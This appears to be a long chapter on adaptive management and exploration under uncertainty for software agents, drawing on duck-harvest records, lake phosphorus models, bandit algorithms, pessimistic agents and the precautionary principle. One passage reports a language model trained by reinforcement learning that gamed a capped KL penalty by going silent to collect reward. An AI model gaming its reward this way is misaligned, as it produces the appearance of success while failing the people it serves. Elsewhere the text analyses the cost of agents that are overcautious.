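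Even if nothing deteriorates, pausing is worthwhile only if the agent will get useful information and be able to act on it. An agent that asks an administrator who is on leave learns nothing until the administrator returns. By then, the answer is no help if the agent's permission to make the change has lapsed or if nobody restarts the agent. So before pausing, an agent should record what it expects to learn, from whom and by when, and what should happen if no answer comes. In the example, an agent that keeps waiting for news that never arrives costs the company 2 a month. In the third month, the total passes 5, which is what converting without any news was worth.

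## Choose between learning from ordinary operation and deliberate experiment

A company that waits for news learns from what other firms do. If it keeps operating instead, it learns from its own results, whether or not it set out to. It then has to decide whether those results teach it enough or whether to experiment deliberately to get better information. Passive managers accept whatever they learn from ordinary operation, while active managers include the value of better information when they compare actions. Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, calls this distinction important but somewhat ambiguous. Writing the passive and active decision rules as equations removes most of the ambiguity.

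### The two rules

Let x be the state of the system, such as the number of ducks, and U(x, a) the immediate reward from action a. Let γ be the discount factor and p the list of probabilities that the manager gives to the rival models. A passive manager solves

W(x) = max_a { U(x, a) + γ × E_p[ W(x′) ] }

where x′ is the next state and E_p averages over the models as well as over chance. The calculation treats p as fixed forever. The manager takes the best action, observes x′, revises p by Bayes' theorem, and then solves the whole problem again with the new p. An active manager solves

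V(x, p) = max_a { U(x, a) + γ × E_p[ V(x′, p′) ] }

where p′ is what p will become once the manager has seen x′. Beliefs are now part of the state, as in the dual control that Walters and Hilborn applied to salmon. Dynamic programming finds V by starting from a guess, computing the right-hand side for every combination of state and beliefs, using the results as the next guess, and repeating until the numbers stop changing.

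Reinforcement learning theorists call an agent certainty-equivalent if it plans as though its current estimate of the environment were exact, and Bayes-optimal if it solves the second equation. The Bayes-optimal agent is the active manager, and the certainty-equivalent agent is a passive manager who relies on the best-fitting model. Other passive managers average over several models, as in the first equation. Bond and Loomis (2008) distinguish these two kinds of passive manager in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*.

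A manager who averages the models with a fixed p plans as though the true model were redrawn at random at every step. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of destroying a database each time under one model and no chance under another, and the models are equally likely. The probability that the database survives twenty uses is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or 56%, but the manager would calculate 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

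A small example shows how the two rules differ. An agent runs a nightly job by a familiar method that earns 5 a night. A new method would earn 10 a night with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and a single night's trial would settle which. The passive agent compares 4 with 5 and keeps the familiar method. It never gets any data about the new one, so it never changes its mind. With γ = 0.9, the active agent values the familiar method at 50 and a trial at

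0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 67

so it runs the trial. If a failed trial destroyed the database for good, the second term would be zero and the trial would be worth 40. The active agent would then leave the new method alone.

An active agent can't do worse on average than a passive one, judged by its own prior, because it could always choose the passive agent's actions. But active planning can take a lot of computation. Bond and Loomis had two models, so they could represent beliefs with one number, and they used a grid of 41 values for it. Ten models would need nine such numbers, and an equally fine grid could have up to 41⁹ points, which is more than 300 trillion. Designers therefore often use a simpler rule, such as optimism or pessimism about untested actions, and many managers plan passively.

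### What ordinary operation cannot teach

One of Walters and Holling's two objections to passive learning is that it confuses the effects of management with those of the environment. Duck regulators allow more hunting when ducks and ponds are plentiful. If a drought follows and the population drops, either the hunters or the weather could be responsible. Suppose a software agent runs a cleanup task at weekends, when few customers are online, and sees fewer errors on Mondays. It can't tell whether the cleanup or the light traffic made the difference. Running the cleanup on randomly chosen nights would separate the two effects.

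The other objection is that rival models may make the same prediction under the current policy. Ordinary operation will then never tell them apart, even if one of them would recommend a much better policy. When the predictions differ only a little, a short calculation gives the time needed. If results vary with a standard deviation of σ and the two predictions differ by d, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds on the true model by an average of d²/(2σ²). Going from even odds to 95% confidence then takes about

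n = 5.9 × (σ / d)²

observations. This formula gives the earlier figures for the Fraser River, 13 observations at 3 million spawners and about 500 at 2 million. A designer can do this sum for every pair of models before the agent starts. If n is larger than the number of observations the system will ever produce, the designer has to choose between an experiment and permanent ignorance.

### Thirty years of duck seasons

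The American duck programme is the best case for passive learning. When it began in 1995, managers disagreed about whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths (additive) or are offset because fewer ducks then die of other causes (compensatory). They also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces reproduction. Combining two answers to each question gave four models for mid-continent mallards, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service initially weighted them equally.

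After each year's survey, the agency gave more weight to the models that had predicted the population well and less to the others. When it chose the next hunting rules, it did not consider how much it would learn from each option, so the programme was passive.

| Year | Weak effect of crowding | Additive hunting deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2004 | 91% | 58% |
| 2019 | Over 99% | 72% |

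The figures for 2004 come from that year's report by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. The agency nearly settled the question about crowding without running an experiment, probably because counts since 1992 have ranged from about 6 million to 12 million, so the data cover both crowded and uncrowded years. Passive learning was slowest on the question about hunting, which concerned the managers' own actions. To answer it, the agency would have needed large differences in hunting pressure that did not simply follow the weather. After 24 annual counts, the odds favoured additive deaths by only 2.6 to 1. At that average pace, getting from even odds to 95% would take about 75 years.

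The record has other weaknesses. All four models underpredicted the population change from 1998 to 1999, which suggests they lacked some important factor. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service corrected an 11% upward bias in the growth rates it predicted for these mallards, and changed its updating procedure to allow for errors the models had left out. The agency also warns that a model can predict well for reasons unrelated to the biology it describes. There were no full surveys during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, so the agency left the weights unchanged and set the rules from predicted populations.

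By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four weighted models with a single population model. The new model estimates, with margins of error, how much hunting adds to mortality and how much crowding matters, and the agency revises both estimates every year. The agency no longer has to choose between two extremes when the truth may lie between them.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has also changed its objective. In the report with the 2019 weights, it valued harvests less if it expected the population to end up below a goal of 8.5 million. In its report for the 2025 season, it seeks only the largest long-term harvest. Recent liberal seasons may therefore reflect this new objective as well as what the agency has learned.

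Even so, passive management suits this problem. The agency can tighten the rules the next year if the population falls, and it gets a large survey and plenty of natural variation without giving up any hunting for research. In an experiment, the agency would have had to set seasons stricter or looser than it thought best across much of a continent, and the results would have been useful only if they could change the rules.

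The current argument about mallards shows the limits of this approach. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports on the survey that the agency released in September, which found the mallard low even though the total for all ducks was almost steady at 33.4 million. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* describes a panel whose members blamed drought and the loss of wetlands rather than hunting. It adds that current harvests are still sustainable according to the agency's models, and that liberal seasons are likely again in 2027–28. The panel may well be right, but a long run of liberal seasons provides little direct evidence of how stricter ones would have affected mallard numbers.

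The agency has also changed how it issues the rules. For the 2018 to 2025 seasons, it published the final rules an average of seven days before hunting began. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces the yearly federal regulations with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the data justify different limits. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) announced in August that the change was going ahead. Biologists will still assess the populations and the agency will still decide on harvests every year, so the learning cycle should be as fast as before.

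### Active does not mean bold

A manager who plans to learn can be more cautious than one who does not, though many people assume that such a manager will experiment more. In *Experimental or precautionary?*, Hauser and Possingham (2008) computed the best harvests of an imaginary population over a range of time horizons, both for a passive manager and for an active one, who plans to learn. Over short and medium horizons, the active manager sometimes preferred an action with known, moderate benefits to an uncertain one whose expected benefits were slightly larger.

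The company deciding whether to convert its customer records shows one way this can happen. A passive planner assumes its beliefs will stay the same and converts at once, while an active planner expects to hear from other firms within a month and waits.

In a model of a shallow lake, Bond and Loomis found that the active manager was sometimes more cautious than the passive one and sometimes bolder. Farms around the lake earn more if they let more phosphorus run into it, but phosphorus pollutes the water. Above a critical concentration, the lake also starts to recycle phosphorus that it already holds. On a scale from 0 to 1, next year's concentration is

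0.02 + 0.1 × (this year's concentration) + (phosphorus from farms) + noise

plus 0.2 if this year's concentration is at or above the critical level. Each year's payoff is 1.5 times the phosphorus from farms minus the square of the concentration. The manager knows everything except the critical level, which is either 0.2 or 0.7.

When the phosphorus concentration is below 0.2 or above 0.7, the two models make the same prediction, so a reading can't change the manager's beliefs. If the lake is in either range and the manager gives the two models even odds, the active manager allows less phosphorus than the passive one. A likely reason is that allowing less phosphorus, which is also the more cautious choice, makes the lake more likely to end up between 0.2 and 0.7, where a reading is informative. With the noise in this model, a manager who aims for a concentration of 0.51 lands in that range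 about 90% of the time, while one who aims for 0.68 does so only 56% of the time.

Between the two possible thresholds, 0.2 and 0.7, the active manager allows more phosphorus than the passive one. Bond and Loomis count any departure from the passive policy as experimentation, but that label is doubtful here because the next reading separates the two models equally well however much phosphorus the manager allows. Part of the difference seems to arise because the passive manager assumes the threshold is drawn afresh each year, and so guards against a threshold of 0.2 this year and 0.7 the next, which is impossible under either model. The active manager expects to learn soon which threshold is real, and so has less reason to limit phosphorus.

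The active policy differed from the passive one at some concentrations whenever the manager gave the lower threshold a probability between 0.4 and 1, but the gains were small. In one pair of simulated histories, active management improved the first twenty years' results by 0.4% if the true threshold was 0.2 and by 2.6% if it was 0.7. When Bond and Loomis ran 1,000 simulations for each threshold, the active manager did better in 89% of them with a threshold of 0.7 but in only 45% with a threshold of 0.2, because extra phosphorus does more harm if recycling starts at a lower concentration.

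The gains were small partly because the passive manager learned too. In the simulated histories, both managers became confident of the true threshold within 31 years, and after that they behaved alike. Mistakes were also reversible. If the threshold is 0.7, stopping all phosphorus from farms usually ends the recycling within a year. If it is 0.2, a recycling lake with no phosphorus from farms settles around 0.24, but random variation takes it below the threshold in more than a third of years. Because the lake can always recover, these results are weak evidence about systems that can't.

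### How the discount factor changes the answer

How much discounting reduces the value of an experiment depends on how long the experiment takes. In the example of the nightly job, a harmless trial is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/3. That threshold is low because one night settles the question. Slow experiments are much more sensitive. Suppose an experiment costs 1 a year for thirteen years, the number of observations that the sockeye managers would need, and brings a gain every year after that. To pay for itself, the expected yearly gain has to be at least

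- 0.14 if γ is 0.99
- 0.95 if γ is 0.95
- 2.9 if γ is 0.90

Bond and Loomis used a discount factor γ of 0.99, which favors experiments. Hauser and Possingham point out that the best model may also change before an experiment's benefits have made up for its losses. An agent's designer can allow for this by lowering γ. If there is a 5% chance at each step that a software update makes the lesson obsolete, the designer should replace 0.99 with 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, when calculating the lesson's value.

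This adjustment should not apply to permanent damage, which an update will not repair. A loss of 1 at every step, starting with the next, counts as a total loss of 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only 9 when γ is 0.90. Lowering the discount factor is a poor way to make an agent cautious because, although it gives the agent less reason to run experiments for what they teach, it also makes the agent more willing to risk something irreplaceable for a small immediate gain.

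### How careful learners can wreck a lake

In *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) modelled managers who plan passively. The managers update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and choose the policy with the highest expected value, yet they repeatedly cause a lake to collapse. The lake recycles phosphorus only above a threshold, but the managers consider two models, one in which it never recycles phosphorus and one in which it always does.

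The numbers from Bond and Loomis's lake, with the true threshold at 0.7, show how the cycle works:

1. While the lake is clear, the readings fit the model without recycling, and the managers become more and more confident in it.
2. Under that model, extra phosphorus does only gradual harm. The managers allow more of it until the concentration reaches 0.68, where the extra pollution would outweigh the extra income. Managers who knew about the threshold would stop at 0.51 to leave a margin.
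3. At 0.68, ordinary variation carries the lake past 0.7 in about 44% of years. At 0.51 it would do so in about 9%.
4. Recycling begins and the concentration rises well above what the managers predicted. A typical reading now multiplies the odds on the other model by about 2.7. If the managers were 95% sure that the lake never recycles, it takes three such readings to bring them to even odds. In the meantime they keep allowing too much phosphorus.
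5. Once they believe that the lake always recycles, they cut the phosphorus from farms by 0.2 to compensate. The lake soon drops below the threshold and recycling stops.
6. The readings fit the first model again, so the managers let the farms' phosphorus rise, and the lake returns to the edge.

Each model is right on one side of the threshold, but no mixture of the two gives the managers a reason to stay away from it. Bayes' theorem can only redistribute probability among the models on the list. More data can make things worse, because each clear year increases the managers' confidence in the wrong model. After ten clear years, it takes about ten bad ones to return their confidence to its starting level.

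Active learning with the same two models would not solve the problem either, because an experiment would mainly show which side of the threshold the lake was on that year. Bond and Loomis's lake is an improvement because both of its models include a threshold, and the manager only has to find out where it is. But readings taken well below a threshold don't show where it is. Managers may have to cross it to find it, which is tolerable if the lake recovers but may be ruinous if it doesn't.

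A software agent can get into the same cycle. Suppose a server slows down gradually as its load rises, then fails suddenly at some limit. If the agent considers only two models, "this server is fast" and "this server is slow", it tends to add load after every quiet week and back off after every failure until the server looks fast again. The designer should include a model with a sudden limit, even if the data so far can be explained without one.

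### Planning with averages

The lake's managers had the wrong models, but a planner can fail even with accurate data if it reduces several possible outcomes to their average. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) call this the mean trap in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*. They study planners that use a learned model to predict, in compressed form, what a camera would show after each action. Engineers usually train such a model to minimise its squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If an agent crossing thin ice will either reach the far side or fall through, the model predicts a state halfway between the two. No real crossing ends in that state, and the planner doesn't account for the possible fall.

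Their theorem compares two environments, each with a crossing and a safe detour. Let L be the length of an episode, T the number of steps the crossing takes when it succeeds, and p the probability of falling through. An agent that falls can never reach the goal, so it uses up all L steps. In the first environment the crossing is safe, and its first step leads to exactly the halfway state. In the second, the first step leads to the far side or to a fall, and the average of these is the same halfway state. A planner that knows only the average receives identical predictions in both. Its expected losses in the two environments, compared with the best policy in each, add up to at least

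p × (L − T) / 2

rounded down to a whole number. With a 100-step episode, a 20-step crossing and a 50% risk, this comes to 20 steps. To prove it, Chowdhury and colleagues choose a detour that is equally costly to get wrong either way, which here means one of 40 steps.

| | Crossing is safe | Crossing fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps by the crossing | 20 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 |
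| Steps by the detour | 40 | 40 |
| Loss from choosing the crossing | 0 | 20 |
| Loss from choosing the detour | 20 | 0 |

If the planner takes the crossing with probability q, it has to use the same q in both environments. It loses 20(1 − q) in the first and 20q in the second, so the total is 20 whatever q is. More search or a different scoring rule can't help, since the planner's predictions don't distinguish the two environments.

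The proof works like the one about the two buttons, except that in that case nobody could know which button was the good one before pressing it. Here the training data include the falls, but the mean-only planner loses that information by averaging the outcomes before valuing the result. The passive rule in the first equation avoids this mistake because it values each possible outcome and then averages the values. The order makes no difference if value changes in proportion to the outcome, but it matters a great deal near a threshold.

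The remedy is to predict several separate futures for each plan and average their scores. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a planner loses nothing in either environment if it has enough perfect samples and correct estimates of the time to the goal. They also tested a practical version in simulation. On four tasks with irreversible hazards, the success rate rose from 70.1% with one predicted future to 91.4% with eight, and using 32 did not help further. The single-future planner still trailed by 12 to 26 percentage points on every task when it was given more than twenty times as much search, so that it took as long to plan.

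The score has to treat getting into a state differently from getting out of it. A fallen agent may be close to the goal, so a score based on distance can rate its position well. Travel time is a better measure, but only if the time from A to B can differ from the time from B to A. If falling takes one step, a symmetric measure also counts climbing out as one step. On the same four tasks, with both versions planning a single sequence of actions, the success rate was 61.1% with a symmetric measure and 88.9% with an asymmetric one.

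The improved planner had the highest average success rate over nine tasks, 66.8%, compared with 45.4% for the original planner. It did not help where planning already failed for other reasons. When the task was to push a block around a pit, the improved planner succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the original planner, which pushed straight across. The method learns that a fall is permanent from recorded episodes in which agents fell and never got out, so it can't learn this from records that contain no accidents.

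One of the tasks shows the benefit of planning to learn. Two doors lead to a goal, each ten steps away, and one of them, chosen at random, is locked. An agent that guesses wrong needs eight extra steps, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds two steps, for a total of 12. The detour saves steps only if the planner can choose its later actions based on what the switch shows, which is impossible when it commits to one sequence of actions in advance. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, allowing plans to branch in this way raised the success rate from 59% to 87%. The branching planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, and the non-branching planner never did.

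On the ice, branching made no difference, because the agent got no warning before it fell. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that branching lowers the expected time only if the agent observes something useful before the irreversible outcome. Some software tools can provide such an observation. For example, a database tool might preview the rows a deletion would remove. An agent that plans one fixed sequence will skip the preview as a wasted step, so the designer should either let its plans depend on what the preview shows or require the preview before every deletion.

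## Decide how cautious to be about untested actions

An agent that could solve the active manager's equation would need no separate rule for untested actions, because the equation already accounts for both what a trial might teach and what it might destroy. Solving it takes too much computation for most agents, so designers use simpler rules. The two obvious ones are to assume the best about an untested action or to assume the worst.

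### Assuming the best

Theorists study the optimistic rule in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Suppose an agent sends each query to one of two servers and earns 1 if the answer arrives in time. Server A has answered 70 of 100 queries in time, and server B has answered 1 of 3. An agent that always picks the server with the higher observed average will use A from now on, even if B's true rate is 90%.

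Lattimore and Szepesvari (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, describe the alternative, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty: the agent acts as though the world were as good as the data plausibly allow. In one version of the standard algorithm, UCB1, the agent picks the option with the highest index, where

index = average reward so far + √(3 ln t / (2N))

Here t is the number of queries so far and N is the number sent to that server. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried options. A's index is 0.96 and B's is 1.86, so the agent tries B again. If B really answers only 40% of queries in time, its index drops below A's after about 20 more attempts, and the agent goes back to A.

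Optimism works because an agent that overestimates an action will try it and get data that correct the mistake, whereas an agent that wrongly fears an action may avoid it forever and never find out it was wrong.

The waste is also small in the long run. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound under which an agent almost always stops choosing an inferior option after trying it 6 ln T / Δ² times, where T is the total number of steps and Δ is the gap in average reward. For a gap of 0.3, that is 614 tries in 10,000 steps and 921 in a million. The wasted share falls from 6% to less than 0.1%, so regret is sublinear.

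Now suppose the company adds a server C with a fault that permanently takes down all three servers when C receives its first query. The bonus for an option with no trials is unlimited, so the agent sends its next query to C. It then has an accurate estimate of C but no working server to use, and its regret grows by 0.7 with every later query. An agent that used A but picked a server at random 1% of the time would take 300 queries on average to reach C. The optimistic agent tries C immediately because it expects more from actions it knows less about.

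### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that does the reverse. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. It updates the probabilities of its models of the world by Bayes' theorem.
2. It keeps the most probable models, starting from the top, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, such as 95%.
3. It computes the expected reward of each plan under every model it has kept, and takes the lowest figure as the plan's value.
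4. It selects the plan with the highest value.
5. It lets a mentor act instead if that value is 0, or if it estimates that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

Taking the highest figure in the third step instead of the lowest would give an optimistic agent.

The choice of β matters a great deal. Suppose an agent has a familiar cleanup command worth 0.5 and an untested one for which it has three models.

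| Model of the new command | Probability | Value of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than the old one | 80% | 0.9 |
| Slightly better | 16% | 0.6 |
| Destroys the database | 4% | 0 |

With β at 95%, the agent keeps only the top two models and ignores a 4% chance of losing the database. The new command's worst value under those two models is 0.6, so the agent uses it. With β at 97%, the agent keeps all three models, the new command's worst value falls to 0, and the agent stays with the familiar command.

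Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers cannot define the event. The proof compares the true world with a hypothetical one that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. Until the event happens, both worlds produce the same observations, so the hypothetical world never becomes less probable relative to the true one. If the agent keeps the hypothetical world among its models, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0.

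The chance that the agent breaks this rule is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is one in a million, β must be 99.999999% to bring this bound down to 1%. The agent then also has to take into account every other danger to which it assigns a probability above one in a hundred million. The theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters, so the agent would probably let its mentor handle a company's first sale in a new country.

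The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor, however. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect that such an agent could often outdo people by using patterns that people overlook, but their argument is informal, and the agent needs far too much computation to build.

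### "Wouldn't" and "mightn't"

Developers of language models use a milder form of caution. They train a model by reinforcement learning but penalise it for departing from a base model that imitates human writing. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If the trained model always takes an action to which the base model gives probability q, the penalty is ln(1/q), which is about 3 when q is 1 in 20 and infinite when q is 0.

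One way to make an agent cautious is to keep its actions close to those of a model trained to imitate a person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this gives little protection in new situations. A careful imitator has no record of what the person would do there, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take, and the agent can then take them. More training data helps very slowly, because simple new situations keep arising, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

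In one experiment, the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a chat and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped the total penalty for each conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent incurred much of the allowed penalty early by switching to complete silence. Staying silent then added little to the penalty, and the student's empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time. This was a harmless failure in a weak system, but the agent exploited behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out.

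Cohen and colleagues propose "don't do anything I mightn't do" instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives a 10% probability to deleting a table, and an equally likely model gives 0. An ordinary imitator would use the average, 5%, and let the agent delete the table for a penalty of 3. The pessimistic imitator gives 0, which rules the deletion out. When the models disagree, their lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder as its chance of asking for help. As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the agent can't do anything that the person would never do. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this imitator, so the researchers could not test it.

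### What fear costs

Pessimism makes an agent much more likely to be too cautious to lift its arm. Suppose keeping still earns 0.5 per step, while lifting the arm earns 1 per step, or 0 forever if lifting it is fatal. An agent that maximises expected value lifts the arm unless it thinks death is more than 50% likely. A pessimistic agent with β set to 99% refuses even if it thinks death is only 1% likely.

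Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad prior can trap even an agent that isn't pessimistic. For any policy that a computer can follow, they construct a prior that makes the idealised agent AIXI follow it. The prior gives most of its probability to a world that looks normal until the agent departs from the policy, after which all rewards are zero. In one case, this world has a probability of 91%. The expected reward from departing is then at most 0.091, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Everything it sees while following the policy fits both this world and the normal one, so the 91% never changes.

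Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on the same kind of hypothesis, in which the world is fine until some act and worthless afterward. This hypothesis can stop an agent from lifting its arm as well as from destroying a database, and an agent that avoids both can't learn which is harmful. A mentor can show that lifting an arm is safe by doing it and surviving. Leike and Hutter built their prior deliberately, so it doesn't show that such caution is common. But a designer who warns an agent that every unlisted command may be catastrophic could accidentally make it similarly cautious.

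In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to measure how much reward an agent loses when a filter makes it cautious. The filter blocks an action if the most alarming plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the options with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. When the filter considered many theories, it blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. When it considered few, explosions were common. Intermediate settings performed much like a filter that averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem.

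### The precautionary principle

Environmental regulators have long disagreed about the same choice. Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with an activity until people fully understand its possible harms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection where damage may be serious or irreversible.

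The law professor Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Spraying a marsh may poison birds and leaving it alone may let malaria spread, so the principle forbids both. Too much caution can also keep people from learning what would make them safer. Kosoy points out that the first experimenters with electricity arguably knew too little physics to rule out a disaster, but had few other ways to learn more.

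Defenders reply that critics attack an extreme version rather than the one supporters intend. Critics accept some precaution. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* compares it to insurance and grants that preventing a small chance of complete disaster can be worth the expense. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule. Under it, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the other options could end unacceptably, and gains beyond what that option guarantees matter little. *There is no core to precaution* disputes that any single formula can capture precaution. Other critics object that Gardiner's conditions hold in too few of the cases that worry supporters.

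Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that considers only the dangers of acting. It has less force against Cohen and Hutter's agent, which also judges inaction by its worst case and can usually rank the two. If every option has a worst case of 0, the agent passes the decision to its mentor, who may not know the answer either. Gardiner's conditions help a designer judge when worst-case reasoning sacrifices little. An agent tidying old files loses little by leaving a doubtful one alone, but an agent choosing a treatment for a dying patient may lose a great deal by refusing everything untested.

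### Paying for pessimism in safe worlds

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this trade-off. Its agents chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls.

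The worst-case agent used ordinary Bayesian learning to find out which arm gave higher rewards. But it did not assign a probability to the world being risky, and it valued each action by whichever case was worse for that action, a risky world or a safe one. The Bayesian agents started with a specific probability that the world was risky, which was sometimes badly wrong.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
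|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the worst-case agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly believed the world was safe. Posterior sampling hardly helped the mistaken Bayesian, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. Even the worst-case agent had some catastrophes, because it had to pull both arms to learn which one to avoid.

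When only 1% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The median leaves out rare disasters, but the Bayesian's choice is still better on average when they are included. If the world is risky with probability α, pulling the higher-reward arm yields 0.7 − 10α on average, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so it is the better choice as long as α is below 4%. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the limit would be 0.04%, and the worst-case agent would be right even at 1%. Pessimism protects against a wrong prior, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability.

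These agents could also keep playing after a catastrophe, so the experiment involves large losses rather than true traps. A Bayesian agent that lost 1,000 still learned to switch arms.

### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

Kosoy proposes that an agent be optimistic where resolving its uncertainty would do little harm and pessimistic where it would do a lot. The agent would try server B, since a few slow answers would settle the question, and leave C alone. Managers on the Fraser would likewise test a larger salmon stock but not a smaller one.

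One way to apply the rule is to start with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis and expand from there. If each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions, a program can efficiently check whether this process will get stuck. Kosoy suggests that the rule may be a good enough approximation, but doesn't claim that it is optimal and leaves open what regret bounds it would satisfy.

This is better advice than either extreme, but the agent has to know how much harm a test will do before running it. An agent unaware of the fault in C would class the first query as low-harm. The agent therefore has to judge harm from labels and tested undos, and it should treat an unlabelled action as harmful. Harm is also a matter of degree. In the trap experiment, pulling the higher-reward arm throughout a run gains 40 in a safe world, while a single pull in a risky one loses about 10 on average. Whether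 that pull is a low-harm test depends on how likely the world is to be risky, which the agent doesn't know.

An agent that refuses an action because it might cause harm should look for a harmless way to test it. For example, the company can test C on an isolated copy, where a crash harms nothing else. If the agent finds no such test, it should report the probability and size of the loss that led it to refuse, so that a person can judge whether the risk deserves that much weight.

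## Limit how much each experiment can damage

A company can test a doubtful server on an isolated copy. Many systems have no faithful copy, so somebody has to try the uncertain action on the real system, but the designer can still choose how much of it to expose. Walters and Holling argue that the risks of experimenting on a single, unique system often outweigh the value of what managers would learn, but that the balance changes drastically when there are several similar units, such as lakes, that they can manage separately.

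### Ten units and a temporary loss

In their example, a manager has ten units, and each yields 1.0 a year under the present policy. A new policy would yield 1.2 if an optimistic hypothesis is true and 0.5 if a conservative one is. Let p be the probability of the conservative hypothesis, under which the new policy fails. A manager who expects to learn nothing should adopt the new policy only if

0.5p + 1.2(1 − p) > 1

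which means that p must be below 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, the manager should treat no units, and below it all ten.

A manager who plans to learn should experiment more. Walters and Holling calculated the best number of units to treat each year, assuming each unit's yearly result has a standard deviation of 0.5. The manager should treat all ten if p is below about 0.45, and fewer as p rises above that. At p = 0.4, treating a unit loses 0.08 on average in the first year, but the results improve every later decision. With this much noise, about three results are enough to go from even odds to 95% confidence, so the manager learns about as much from treating three units for one year as from treating one unit for three years.

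If good and bad years affect all the units together, each extra unit adds less information. The manager should then treat fewer units and stop experimenting at a lower value of p. A scientist who wanted the most precise comparison would treat five units and leave five alone, whatever the value of p.

These results depend on the assumption that the effects of the new policy are unlikely to last more than a year. The manager can therefore treat all ten units, find out that the policy was a mistake, and have ten healthy units again the next year.

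### The same units when the damage is permanent

Suppose instead that a failed trial leaves the treated units at 0.5 forever. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two hypotheses be equally likely, let one trial year reveal which is true, and add up the results over 20 years without discounting. If n is the number of units in the trial, the expected gains over carrying on as before are

damage lasts one year: 19 − 0.15n

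damage is permanent: 19 − 4.9n

The 19 is the expected benefit of using the new policy on all ten units for the remaining 19 years if it turns out to work.

| Units in the trial | Gain if damage lasts one year | Gain if damage is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 18.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 17.5 | −30.0 |

The size of the trial hardly matters when damage is temporary, but when damage is permanent, treating one unit is worthwhile and treating four is not. If the manager treats all ten, they learn the result too late to protect any of them, so the trial is worthwhile only if p is below 2/7, the same limit as for a manager who expects to learn nothing.

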